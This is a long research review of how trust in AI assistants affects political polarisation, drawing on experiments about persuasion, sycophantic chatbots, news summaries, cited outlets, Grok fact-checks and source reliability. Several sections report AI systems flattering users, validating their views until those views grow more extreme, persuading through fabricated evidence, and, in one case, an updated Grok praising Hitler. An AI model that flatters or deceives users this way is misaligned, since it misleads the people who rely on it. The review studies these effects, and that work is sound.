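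If a fixed text works as well as a chatbot, neither conversation nor trust in the chatbot seems necessary. Petrova (2026), in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, describes similar results, in which customised messages and deep conversations with AI moderated people's political views no better than a single basic argument. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, conversation was much more persuasive than a one-line hint, but the hint gave an answer without an argument for it.

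### Ordinary assistants and political knowledge

People do not usually ask an assistant to argue with them. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six widely used models. Three-quarters used the model as a discussion partner on policy proposals, on subjects such as taxes, energy and AI. The rest talked about travel.

The conversations about policy hardly changed the difference in average opinion between Democrats and Republicans (+0.03 on a scale from 0 to 10). The overall spread of opinion (standard deviation) rose by about 0.1, which was statistically significant compared with before the conversations but not compared with the travel group (p = 0.07). The spread can grow without widening the partisan gap if people within each party move apart. Hewitt and colleagues measured opinions right after the conversation and did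 not measure hostility.

Hewitt and colleagues took the proposals from earlier deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefings, questions experts and debates in small groups. Average opinion tended to shift in similar directions in the polls and the chatbot conversations, but the polls also narrowed the partisan gap, by 0.31 points. The researchers suggest that models may be more sycophantic than human opponents, though they did not test this. Meeting opponents in person might also explain the difference.

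People's opinions of the models seem to have mattered little. Participants generally rated GPT-5 as less accurate, compelling or enjoyable than the other models, but all six had similar effects on their views.

Assistants can still make people better informed. *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports a survey of 2,499 adults around the 2024 general election. Of those who used chatbots, 32% said they had used one for information relevant to their vote, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters. The institute then ran trials in which 2,858 people researched political issues, such as immigration and criminal justice, with either a chatbot or a search engine.

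In these trials, belief in true claims rose and belief in false ones fell, to almost the same extent whether people used an AI assistant or a search engine. The trials measured knowledge after a short session, not polarisation. If people on both sides move towards the same facts, belief polarisation should fall, but a search engine would apparently be just as useful for this.

In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025) tested how hearing from a chatbot and from other people affects political beliefs. In late 2024, 1,265 people took part in live sessions of 10 to 28 participants. They rated how much they believed a political statement, read three other responses and could then change their rating. In the control group, all three responses came from other participants. In the treatment group, one came from a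 chatbot that had the correct answer and tailored its argument to the reader's likely news sources and preferred style.

On a five-point scale, ratings moved 0.35 points towards the truth with the chatbot and 0.10 without it. When participants could choose whom to follow, 70% of the treatment group followed the chatbot at least once. The people the treatment group followed also had more accurate beliefs than those the control group followed. The chatbot made beliefs more accurate both among participants who were sceptical of the media and among those who were not.

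Proma and colleagues measured accuracy during one session, not polarisation. All their chatbots argued for the same, correct answer. If each chatbot had supported its own user's opinion, the network could have divided, because people tended to follow others who shared their views.

### Agreeable chatbots

Rathje and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people to test chatbots that support the user's opinion. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a version told to validate their view, one told to question it, or one given no special instructions. A control group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment used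 GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and health care.

The validating chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the questioning chatbots did the reverse. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) note in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that the models without special instructions had no effect on political attitudes. The experiments measured how extreme each person's own view was after a brief conversation, so they don't directly show whether chatbots affect dislike of opponents.

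People preferred the validating chatbots and considered them unbiased, but considered the questioning ones highly biased. The questioning chatbots still moderated people's views, although DiGiuseppe and Robison's results suggest that seeming biased should have made them less persuasive. Similarly, CNN changed the beliefs of Fox viewers who did not trust it.

In the third experiment, some chatbots presented facts and others only validated or disagreed. People's views became more extreme mainly because of one-sided facts, while their enjoyment came from validation. An assistant that stopped validating its users could therefore still make their views more extreme if it kept selecting facts that supported them.

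Selected evidence can raise confidence even when every item is true. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports a non-political experiment in which people tried to work out a hidden rule about numbers with a chatbot's help. An ordinary chatbot raised their confidence by an average of 5.4 points over three rounds. Its behaviour was indistinguishable from that of a chatbot instructed to supply examples that fitted the user's guess.

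Agreeable chatbots can also increase trust. Cheng and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, report three experiments on personal conflicts, with 2,405 participants in total. A single interaction with a sycophantic model made people more convinced that they were right, less willing to repair the conflict, and more trusting of the model. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence flatters users into bad behavior* adds that people often described the flattering models as fair and honest. Cheng and colleagues did not measure political polarisation. Conlon and Schwardmann also point out that the comparison was with a less agreeable model rather than with no AI advice.

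The University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* describes an experiment in which people discussed autonomous vehicles with a chatbot and could often sense when it was trying too hard to please them. Conlon and Schwardmann report that agreement without flattery increased trust in this experiment, while people's attitudes remained largely unchanged. Higher trust in a chatbot therefore need not make people more extreme.

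Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment gives the best reason to doubt that sycophancy always divides people. In March 2026, 1,510 Americans each made 10 decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much of $3 to give to a stranger. Only a few concerned public policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then discussed some decisions with a chatbot, for about three minutes each, and made the others without one.

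The standard chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. A version instructed to be more sycophantic had a smaller effect, but it did not push people detectably further apart than having no conversation. Of 249 researchers who predicted the results, 82% expected the standard chatbot to push people apart.

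Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people learn from the information in an assistant's answers and allow for its usual bias. Suppose one person thinks a claim is 70% likely to be true and another thinks it is 30% likely. Both ask an assistant that endorses a user's view 90% of the time when the view is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. If they know this, they multiply the odds they give their own view by only 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 after an endorsement and by 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25 after a contradiction. If they think the assistant is unbiased and right 90% of the time, they multiply the odds by 9 after an endorsement and by 1/9 after a contradiction.

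| | Probability of own view after an endorsement | Probability of own view after a contradiction | Average gap between the two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who allow for sycophancy | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Users who think the assistant is unbiased | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.53 |

The last column averages over the answers the two people might receive. The same assistant narrows the gap between users who know how sycophantic it is and widens it between users who take its agreement at face value. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who used AI at least weekly converged more than less frequent users, perhaps because they had learned to discount its agreement. Participants who saw Rathje and colleagues' validating chatbots as unbiased were closer to the second row of the table.

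The subject may matter too. Many of the decisions in Conlon and Schwardmann's study had a correct answer or involved facts that participants had overlooked, whereas people often already know the main arguments about abortion or gun control.

The two experiments' results also seem to conflict on whether people want sycophancy, perhaps because the experiments used different comparisons. Rathje and colleagues' participants preferred sycophantic chatbots to one that challenged their views. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than an ordinary chatbot that was already fairly agreeable. People may like about as much agreement as current assistants provide. Hruschka and Appel's participants were much more willing to talk again to the chatbot that disagreed gently and asked questions than to the blunt one, so an assistant may be able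 to challenge people without driving them away.

### Persuasive answers and accurate answers

Trust in an assistant improves people's beliefs only if the answers that persuade them are accurate. DiGiuseppe and Robison cite Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues' *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) as evidence that models can persuade people through deception, so they told ChatGPT not to fabricate evidence. They also cite it for the idea that models persuade partly by supplying a lot of information. A long list of claims may impress a reader who has no time to check them, even if the claims are false.

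How much a model changes people's views also depends on the purpose a company or campaign gives it. Hewitt and colleagues' discussion partners changed people's views less than the models that Hackenburg and colleagues had instructed to persuade. A large change of opinion may therefore show only that somebody designed the conversation to produce it.

Persuasion does not require false claims, however. ChatGPT was highly persuasive in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment despite being instructed to remain truthful. In the AI Security Institute's trials, people learned even from chatbots told to be more persuasive.

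*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) reports an experiment on how an assistant's choice of information and tone affect attitudes to ranked-choice voting, a system in which voters rank the candidates. Participants received search results that favoured or opposed the system, in a neutral or highly sycophantic tone. The slant of the information strongly affected their attitudes, and sycophancy had a smaller effect. People who already knew about the system were less affected by either. The experiment measured attitudes to one policy, not polarisation, but the views of two groups given opposing results would presumably have moved apart.

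Prior trust in AI made people less susceptible to the slanted information, the opposite of what a simple moderation account predicts. A "machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are more objective than people, made them more susceptible. A person can trust an assistant to be useful without assuming it is neutral, as experienced users may do. A single question about trust in AI would combine these two attitudes, which might help explain why DiGiuseppe and Robison found no effect of prior trust.

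### When trust narrowed division and when it widened it

Trust in an AI assistant is most likely to reduce division when the assistant is accurate and makes the same argument to everyone. DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings made people less willing to give up a mistaken belief, so greater confidence in ChatGPT's neutrality should help people on both sides accept the same correction. This applies to beliefs about facts. If only one side has that confidence, the same accurate answers can create a disagreement.

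Trust was more likely to widen division when people trusted an assistant because it agreed with them. People regarded the chatbots that made them more extreme as unbiased, and they trusted models that took their side in personal quarrels. Conlon and Schwardmann's results suggest that an assistant that tends to agree with its users need not push them apart if they allow for that tendency.

These experiments offer little evidence that trust in an assistant reduces dislike of political opponents. None of them raised trust in a randomly chosen group and then measured that dislike. After conversations with partisan chatbots, people showed less affective polarisation but also trusted AI less. In Hruschka and Appel's experiments, affective polarisation depended on how the chatbot treated the participant's views. The partisan chatbots' effects on hostility had disappeared about a month later, whereas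 Walter's chatbot had a lasting effect on opinions about Ukraine.

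## Whether AI assistants in use act as a shared source

Researchers can ensure that an assistant gives everyone in an experiment the same accurate argument, but in ordinary use people pick their own assistant, ask their own questions and usually read the answers alone. Whether assistants can reduce polarisation by acting as a shared source, as network news supposedly did, therefore depends on how similar their answers are and whether people on both political sides accept those answers.

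### What made a national broadcaster a shared source

Everyone who watches the BBC's evening news sees the same bulletin, so viewers who disagree about it are arguing over the same words. A viewer who notices a mistake can get it corrected for everyone.

British broadcasters also have a duty to be impartial, which the regulator Ofcom enforces. The 2019 edition of its Broadcasting Code requires them to report news "with due accuracy" and present it "with due impartiality". What counts as due depends on the subject, the type of programme and the audience's expectations, and a programme need not represent every side of every argument. The standard is higher for major political controversies, on which broadcasters must give due weight to an "appropriately wide range of significant views". Ofcom found that GB News broke this rule in a June 2023 programme in which the politician Richard Tice set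 out his position on such a controversy with too little challenge.

The Code also says that broadcasters should normally correct significant mistakes quickly and on air. Press Gazette reports that after an error in the BBC's *News at Six* in February 2021, the BBC's complaints unit admitted the mistake but thought a note on its website was enough. Ofcom disagreed, and ruled in *BBC News at Six, BBC 1, 26 February 2021, 1800* (2022) that the BBC should have corrected it on air. The ruling came more than a year after the bulletin, so the system can be slow, but the error, the complaint and the decision are all public.

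Unlike a broadcaster, an AI assistant has no bulletin that all its users receive. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) analysed 4.3 million conversations from three public collections. Only 3.9% had any political content, and most of these were requests for practical help, such as information, a draft letter or a summary of an official document. The users were not a representative sample, but two people probably seldom ask an assistant the same political question. When they do, the answers may differ depending on the wording, the product and what the assistant has stored about each user.

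AI companies write and test their own policies instead of following a broadcasting code. In July 2025 the White House required "ideologically neutral" AI from government contractors, and companies have since tuned their models against tests of neutrality. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* that these tests are proprietary, use opaque methods and don't ask people to judge the models' answers.

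A company can also change what an assistant tells all its users at once. The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* recounts how xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, updated its assistant Grok in 2025 so that it would not shy away from politically incorrect claims and would assume that media viewpoints were biased. Within days Grok was praising Hitler, and xAI had to reverse many of the changes. That failure was obvious enough for outsiders to notice, but they might miss a small change in slant.

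Most assistants' mistakes are visible only to the person who asked. Grok is a partial exception because it also answers in public on the social network X, where users tag it under a post and ask whether the post is true. But Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) found in *Asking Grok* that its replies typically reach only small audiences. X's other correction system, Community Notes, displays volunteers' notes beneath the post, where every reader can see them. However, *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok to verify and found a displayed note on only 3.3% of them. Only 30% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, and most of the others referred vaguely to reports or searches.

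### The case for convergence

The philosopher Dan Williams argues in a March 2026 essay, *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*, that assistants can draw people's views together despite all this. In his account, social media moved influence from experts to the general public, and language models are moving some of it back. Hvylya reports that he builds on Matthews's idea of a technology that brings people's pictures of reality closer together, and that he compares assistants to the "intelligence bureaus" the journalist Walter Lippmann proposed a century ago. These bureaus were to gather facts scientifically and explain them to citizens and policymakers.

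One of Williams's reasons is that companies hoping to profit from selling expertise have an incentive to avoid partisan or false answers, which also expose them to legal and reputational risk (quoted in Roper, 2026, *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*). Another is that experts can be partisan and condescending, and people resent being lectured, whereas an assistant can pass on the same expert opinion "without such status threats" (quoted in *Will AI Revive the Centre?*, 2026, a critical post on the blog From Arse to Elbow). Williams accepts that sycophancy and personalisation distort answers, but thinks assistants will still be much more reliable than most of the sources people would otherwise use.

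The Argument adds that only a few companies can afford to train the best models. These companies use overlapping data and hire from the same few thousand researchers, so their models tend to be similar and usually err towards mainstream opinion when they are wrong. The article concedes that people can get an assistant to argue for almost anything, but compares this to the printing press, which produced conflicting books even though a few gatekeeping institutions controlled it. However, two people who read opposing pamphlets don't have a shared source just because the same press printed both, and people who use assistants likewise see the output, not the training data.

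Burn-Murdoch's test for the *Financial Times*, published on 28 March 2026, tried to measure the effect of chatbots' output. In Hvylya's account of the method, each chatbot discussed each of 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey, several times with simulated users. Half of these users had no political background, and the other half had personas based on the beliefs of real Americans. Burn-Murdoch used YouGov polling on which assistants each party's supporters prefer to match simulated users to chatbots.

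Burn-Murdoch found that all the chatbots steered users away from the most extreme positions, even when they had information about a user's politics. Grok steered people towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek steered them towards the centre-left by about the same amount. The chatbots almost never agreed with conspiracy theories about rigged elections or vaccines and autism, which are more common among people who post on social media than in the general population.

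These results cover what chatbots say to simulated users, so they don't show whether real people's opinions would change. A simulated partisan may be easier to persuade than a real one. When Hewitt and colleagues had thousands of Americans discuss policy with widely used models, the gap between Democrats and Republicans hardly changed.

The scale may also exaggerate how extreme the starting positions were. The blog From Arse to Elbow, whose author discussed the data with Burn-Murdoch online, objects that the survey questions were designed to separate Democrats from Republicans, so the "far left" end was roughly Barack Obama's position. If so, some of the people whom the chatbots moved toward the centre held ordinary party views. The blog also notes that opinions still clustered at two ends after this shift.

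The different directions of the nudges matter if the left and the right use different assistants. Suppose political positions run from −10 (left) to +10 (right), and a conversation moves people a fifth of the way towards their assistant's position. For one person on each side, the gap afterwards is:

new gap = 0.8 × old gap + 0.2 × distance between their assistants

The table compares a country where both people use an assistant at −2 with one where the person on the right uses an assistant at +2 instead.

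| | Gap before | Gap after, same assistant | Gap after, different assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong partisans (−8 and +8) | 16 | 12.8 | 13.6 |
| Moderates (−1 and +1) | 2 | 1.6 | 2.4 |

Strong partisans end up closer together whether they use the same assistant or different ones, because the assistants' positions are closer together than their own. Moderates move apart if they use different assistants. Every chatbot can therefore moderate extreme users, as Burn-Murdoch found, while the gap among people near the centre widens.

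Assistants that summarise the news may also make it less heated. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) collected 13,777 articles from 15 American outlets, five each from the left, centre and right. They had the AI tools in three web browsers (Chrome, Edge and Perplexity's Comet) summarise every article, then used language models to rate most features of the articles and summaries.

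| Feature | Articles with the feature whose summary had less of it | Articles without the feature whose summary introduced it |
|---|---|---|
| Ideological bias | 30.8% | 2.6% |
| Anger | 56.1% | 2.3% |
| Fear | 21.2% | 11.7% |

About seven in ten slanted articles therefore got a summary that was no less slanted. Readers still choose the article, so a Fox News reader and a reader of a left-wing site would get calmer versions of different stories. Xia and colleagues measured only the text, so their results don't show whether calmer summaries make readers less hostile.

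The summaries treated the parties differently. They toned down 41% of articles favourable to Republicans but 23% of those hostile to Republicans. Edge made 53% of right-leaning articles more neutral, compared with 34% of left-leaning ones. Xia and colleagues think this may reflect differences in how the original articles expressed their slant, but a Republican who noticed the pattern might see it as bias.

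Assistants can also confirm accurate claims that people doubt, which other correction systems seldom do. Wack and Warren found that Grok rated 51% of posts as true, counting only those on which it gave a clear verdict. Community Notes cannot display a note confirming that a post is accurate, and only 11% of verdicts by the fact-checking site PolitiFact are "True" or "Mostly True". When people on one side reject an accurate report, confirming it could bring them closer to the other side if they believe the assistant.

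### Which outlets assistants cite

Assistants that search the web depend on other people's journalism, and they do not all use the same journalism. For *Revealed* (2026), the British think tank IPPR put 100 news questions to four AI tools with personalisation switched off and examined more than 2,500 links.

ChatGPT cited *The Guardian* in 58% of its answers, *The Telegraph* in 4%, GB News in 3% and the BBC, the UK's main public broadcaster, in none. Google's Gemini also never cited the BBC and used *The Guardian* most, in 53% of answers. But 52.5% of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, cited the BBC. Google produced an overview for only 61 of the questions, so about 32 overviews cited it. Perplexity cited the BBC in 36% of its answers.

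The differences have more to do with contracts and copyright than with editorial judgement. *The Guardian* has a licensing agreement with OpenAI, while the BBC has tried to block AI companies from using its content and threatened Perplexity with legal action. IPPR wants the government to help set up collective licensing and to fund an AI news service led by the BBC. It therefore has a policy to promote, but the counts are simple to check.

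A citation to *The Guardian* doesn't mean that an answer takes the newspaper's political line, since most of its reports on a flood or a court case could have appeared in any outlet. The tests also didn't measure whether the answers disagreed. But someone on the right who sees the same left-leaning newspaper cited in about half the answers could reasonably have doubts about the others. Replacing it with the BBC would have a limited effect, because trust in the BBC is also divided by party.

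AI companies may alter journalism as well as select it. Roper notes that Google has tested a feature that rewrites publishers' headlines, which some media executives see as interference in their editorial decisions.

### Whether partisans use and trust different assistants

AI assistants seem to act as a shared source on X. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, analysed more than 1.5 million fact-checking requests that users addressed to Grok or to Perplexity's bot between February and September 2025. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. Supporters of both parties were more likely to query posts by Republicans than posts by Democrats.

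This sorting matters more if the two bots, Grok and Perplexity, often disagree. They agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both had rated, and on 13.6% one called the claim true and the other called it false. If every Republican asked Grok and every Democrat asked Perplexity, they would get opposite verdicts on about one in seven of these posts.

Wack and Warren (2026) had a Perplexity model judge a sample of posts and found much higher agreement with Grok: the model agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. Part of the difference comes from how agreement was counted. These figures exclude the posts Grok calls "mixed", which are about a fifth of the total, and if all of those counted as disagreements, overall agreement would be roughly 65%. The models were also newer.

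Some of the disagreement comes from posts that are hard to judge. Wack and Warren report that in a later version of Renault and colleagues' study, Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time on 188 posts, while the professionals agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. People who all relied on human fact-checkers would therefore get conflicting verdicts too.

The better evidence about trust comes from an experiment in which Renault and colleagues showed AI fact checks to 1,592 Americans. The fact checks made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact checks do in other studies. However, Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew that a fact check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

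This seems to conflict with He and colleagues' experiments, in which a chatbot's political slant made little difference to how far people followed its verdicts. But those chatbots were new to the participants, whereas Grok has a famous owner and a public history. Partisans may react more to what they already know about a brand than to a slant they notice during one conversation. If so, an assistant could stop being a shared source because of its owner's politics, even if its answers did not change.

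X is also an unusual place to study this, because Grok is part of the platform and its users ask it questions publicly, sometimes to mock the person who wrote the post. The sorting may be weaker among people who ask an assistant privately.

### Whether one answer can win approval from both sides

Stray and colleagues tested whether a politically neutral answer is possible. They define neutrality by how people who disagree react to an answer. They rule out any answer if another would please one side more without pleasing the other less. Of the rest, the neutral answer is the one with the most equal approval from the two sides.

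The study used 20 issues on which Americans disagree about values, such as abortion, gun control and immigration, and based its questions on real Reddit posts, some neutral and some heated. Five models answered in their default manner. GPT-5.4 also wrote answers arguing for each side, and a balanced answer with one short paragraph for each side. The 7,434 participants gave their position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. In the table, 0.5 means neither approving nor disapproving, 0.75 means approving and 1 means strongly approving.

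| Answer | Approval on the conservative side | Approval on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Liberals and conservatives rated the balanced answer almost equally, at a little below "approving" on average, and it was the most neutral of the eight by this definition on 60% of the issues. Liberals liked four of the five default answers more than conservatives did. The two sides rated Grok's almost equally on average, mainly because liberals liked them less than the other models' answers, not because conservatives liked them more. Grok's lean varied by issue, towards liberals on abortion and conservatives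 on deportation.

Approval fell by only about 0.06 when people got a balanced answer instead of one that took their side. This is some evidence against the worry that partisans will abandon any assistant that doesn't flatter them. But in Gentzkow and colleagues' model, even a small advantage in trust is enough to make someone switch outlets, and on some issues approval of the balanced answer fell sharply, by 26% among conservatives on abortion and by 14% among liberals on cutting police budgets. One participant rejected the balanced answer on school vouchers because "there are not two sides of this coin".

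The study measured approval, not whether people felt warmer towards the other side. Participants also didn't know whose answer they were reading, and Renault and colleagues' experiment suggests that the same answer might divide people if it were labelled as Grok's.

The definition works for questions of value, and Stray and colleagues deliberately left out purely factual disputes. In those disputes, an answer that gives each side a paragraph could please both sides while misleading the one that is wrong. *From Arse to Elbow* gives the example of climate change, where broadcasters and other news organisations gave airtime to lobbyists and sceptics for the sake of balance, and so obscured what most experts thought. A shared source sometimes has to tell one side that it is wrong, and will probably lose some of that side's approval when it does.

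### How AI-edited text could shift a whole population

People also encounter AI's opinions in text that appears to come from other people. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested subjects, and told them to keep the writer's meaning. The models still tended to shift posts in a particular direction, for example towards gun control and against atheism. Models from different companies mostly shifted posts in the same direction.

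To see what this might do to a society, the researchers modelled a network in which everyone's opinion is a mixture of their original view and what they read from their contacts. An AI system edits everything they read. In the simplest version:

opinion in the edited post = m × writer's opinion + (1 − m) × AI's own position

Suppose opinions on gun control run from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). One camp starts at 0.2 and another at 0.8, and members read only posts from their own camp. They give 20% of the weight to their original view and 80% to what they read. The AI's position is 0.8 and m is 0.9, so it moves each post a tenth of the way towards 0.8. A first post from the camp at 0.2 comes out at 0.26, a change its writer might not notice. But readers then shift a little and write slightly more favourable posts, which the AI also edits. The camp eventually settles at 0.37, a shift of 0.17,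 which is nearly three times the 0.06 shift in the first post.

The gap between the camps falls from 0.60 to 0.43, which would be an improvement on most measures of ideological polarisation. However, only one camp moves, towards a position that the AI's makers may never have chosen deliberately. The example assumes that the AI edits every post, which is not the case on any platform, and LinkedIn has withdrawn the post-improving feature that the researchers had in mind. In their simulations on data from real social networks, the network also amplified small biases.

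Tsirtsis and colleagues then tested "Explain this post", a feature on X in which Grok adds context to a user's post. On abortion, Grok supported the writer's stance more often when the post was pro-life than when it was pro-choice. Because X has published how the feature works, they were able to trace the difference to a single guideline that X gives the model.

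## How a user can judge when to trust an AI source

Researchers could trace Grok's slant on abortion posts because X had published the instructions behind the feature. Someone who asks an assistant about a tax rule or an election usually has only the answer, perhaps some links, and what they already know to go on. Philosophers and engineers studied this problem long before chatbots, because people also rely on doctors, auditors and autopilots whose work they cannot judge.

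### What well-placed trust requires

In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002), the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that we should aim to place trust with good judgement, not simply to trust more. Her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* describes this as trusting the trustworthy but not the untrustworthy. She says other people's trust is a poor guide, since 50,000 people who buy a biscuit can be wrong. The useful evidence is about honesty, competence, reliability and motivation, and usually relates to a particular claim or task. For example, a parent might trust a schoolteacher to teach arithmetic but not citizenship.

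The criteria of competence and reliability apply easily enough to an AI assistant. Honesty and motivation are harder to apply because it is unclear whether a model has motives, so a user has to ask about the company that trained it.

O'Neill also thinks that well-placed trust comes from active inquiry, including asking questions and tracing claims to sources one can check. She recalls that Socrates worried about writing because readers cannot question a text, and she has a similar worry about broadcasting. A user can question an assistant, which is an advantage over a news bulletin. But the reply to "are you sure?" comes from the same model as the original answer. Kim and colleagues cite many studies in which models changed their answers when someone challenged the answer, reworded the question or asked it again. A user who objects and gets a new answer cannot easily tell whether it is a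 correction or sycophancy.

In *Trust in automation*, the 2004 review behind the idea of calibrated trust, the engineers Lee and See describe the harm that trusting automation too much or too little can do. When the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

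Lee and See warn against poor resolution, in which a user notices that a system is better at some tasks than others but greatly underestimates the difference. They also say trust should be specific to each function and change when the system's capability changes. For an AI assistant, this means trusting it differently with and without web search, and reconsidering that trust after an update.

People can base their trust in a system on its performance, its process (how it works) or its purpose (what its designers built it for). Knowing the purpose helps users judge an autopilot, which has a narrow job, but it helps much less with a general-purpose assistant, which companies offer for almost any question. Users also cannot see most of an assistant's process, though they can often see whether it searched the web.

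Being suspicious of all AI sources is not a safe substitute for judging each one. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people who were very trusting of automation noticed 53% of its failures when its reliability was constant, while less trusting people noticed 19%. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to how capable a system is, though they think this needs more research.

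### Evidence that a non-expert can use

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. He considers the experts' arguments, credentials, interests and past records, and how many other experts agree with them. All of these are harder to use with an AI assistant.

A novice comparing two experts usually cannot judge their premises, but may notice that only one of them answers every objection. Goldman counts this as some evidence of expertise, but warns that quick, smooth replies may show only that someone is a practised debater. Nearly all AI assistants reply quickly and smoothly, and the same assistant can argue just as fluently for the opposite conclusion.

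Credentials work because established experts certify new experts. No profession licenses AI assistants, so the nearest equivalents are test scores and audits, which may not cover the user's question. Grok 4 came second on the BBC news questions, but its successor did poorly on questions about voting.

Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a study of cancer-drug research in which 38% of nonprofit-funded reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A user can also find out who owns an assistant, but ownership is weak evidence about any particular answer. DiGiuseppe and Robison made ChatGPT look left-wing or right-wing by choosing which true facts about Sam Altman to mention. The owner's commercial interest in pleasing users may matter more than the owner's politics, and that interest affects users on the left and the right.

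A second opinion is weaker evidence if it is not independent. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, so someone who has heard the guru learns nothing more from hearing the followers. He argues more generally that a second opinion adds evidence only if the second person is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong.

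Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and an assistant that is right 80% of the time says it is true. The odds that the claim is true are now 4 to 1. If a second, equally accurate assistant agrees, and its errors are independent of the first's, the odds rise to 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. If the second assistant agrees with the first 90% of the time when the first is right and 60% of the time when the first is wrong, its agreement raises the odds only to 6 to 1, or 86%. If it always gives the same answer as the first, the probability stays at 80%. Assistants that learned from similar data and search the same pages probably fall between making independent errors and always giving the same answer.

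In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but denies that Goldman's principle is true in general. He argues that its formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. One reason to doubt the principle is that followers may be good at choosing whom to follow, in which case their choice is evidence too. This helps little with AI assistants, because one assistant does not choose another to follow.

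Goldman thinks an expert's past record may be a novice's best evidence of whether to trust the expert. A novice cannot mark an expert's answers when the expert gives them, but some answers become easy to check later. Few people can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day can see whether it happens. An assistant's user can wait for an election result, or find out whether an office accepts a form. The effect of a tax cut on growth never becomes so obvious. Jones and colleagues found that people did not learn from an assistant's record unless they saw the correct answers. A company may also replace the model before a user has learned much about it.

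### Why agreement is a poor test

People who never see the correct answers may judge a source by how often it agrees with them. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, give a formula for how often this will happen on questions with two possible answers:

agreement = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

Here a is the user's accuracy and b is the source's. The first part is the chance that both are right, and the second is the chance that both are wrong, in which case they give the same wrong answer. The formula assumes that their errors are independent. The table applies it to a user who is right 60% of the time, and adds a source that repeats the user's answer.

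| Source | How often it is right | How often it agrees with the user |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, with independent errors | 90% | 58% |
| Mediocre, with independent errors | 60% | 52% |
| Always agrees with the user | 60% | 100% |

The source that always agrees looks best by far, although it adds nothing to what the user already believed. The other two differ by 30 points in accuracy but by only 6 in agreement. A user would have to ask each source more than 1,000 questions to have a good chance of detecting the 6-point difference in agreement.

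A perfect source would agree with this user only 60% of the time, so agreement well above 60% is a sign that the source shares or copies the user's errors. But people seldom know how accurate they are. Agreement is a better test for someone who knows the subject well. A user who is right 90% of the time would agree with the two independent sources 82% and 58% of the time, but would also need less help.

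People can judge a source by how often it agrees with them, and they can judge it better by giving more weight to questions on which they feel sure. Pescetelli and Yeung tested this with 46 volunteers, who saw two boxes of dots for a fraction of a second, judged which had more, and then heard a virtual adviser's opinion. Participants valued accurate advisers more even when nobody told them the correct answers. In later experiments, the researchers made the advisers' errors depend on the participants' errors, which distorted participants' trust. A sycophantic assistant creates the same problem, because its answer depends on what the user seems to believe. As a precaution, users can ask questions without revealing which answer they expect or hope for.

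### How much a run of correct answers proves

Suppose a user checks 30 randomly chosen answers from an assistant and finds no errors. If the assistant's true error rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^30. An assistant that is wrong 10% of the time would pass the test about 4% of the time. The chance is 5% when p is 9.5%, so at 95% confidence the user can rule out only error rates above 9.5%.

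If a user checks a source's answers and finds no errors, dividing 3 by the number of checks gives roughly the highest error rate the source is likely to have. This limit is about 3% after 100 checks and 1% after 300. If one of 30 answers is wrong, the limit rises from about 10% to about 15%.

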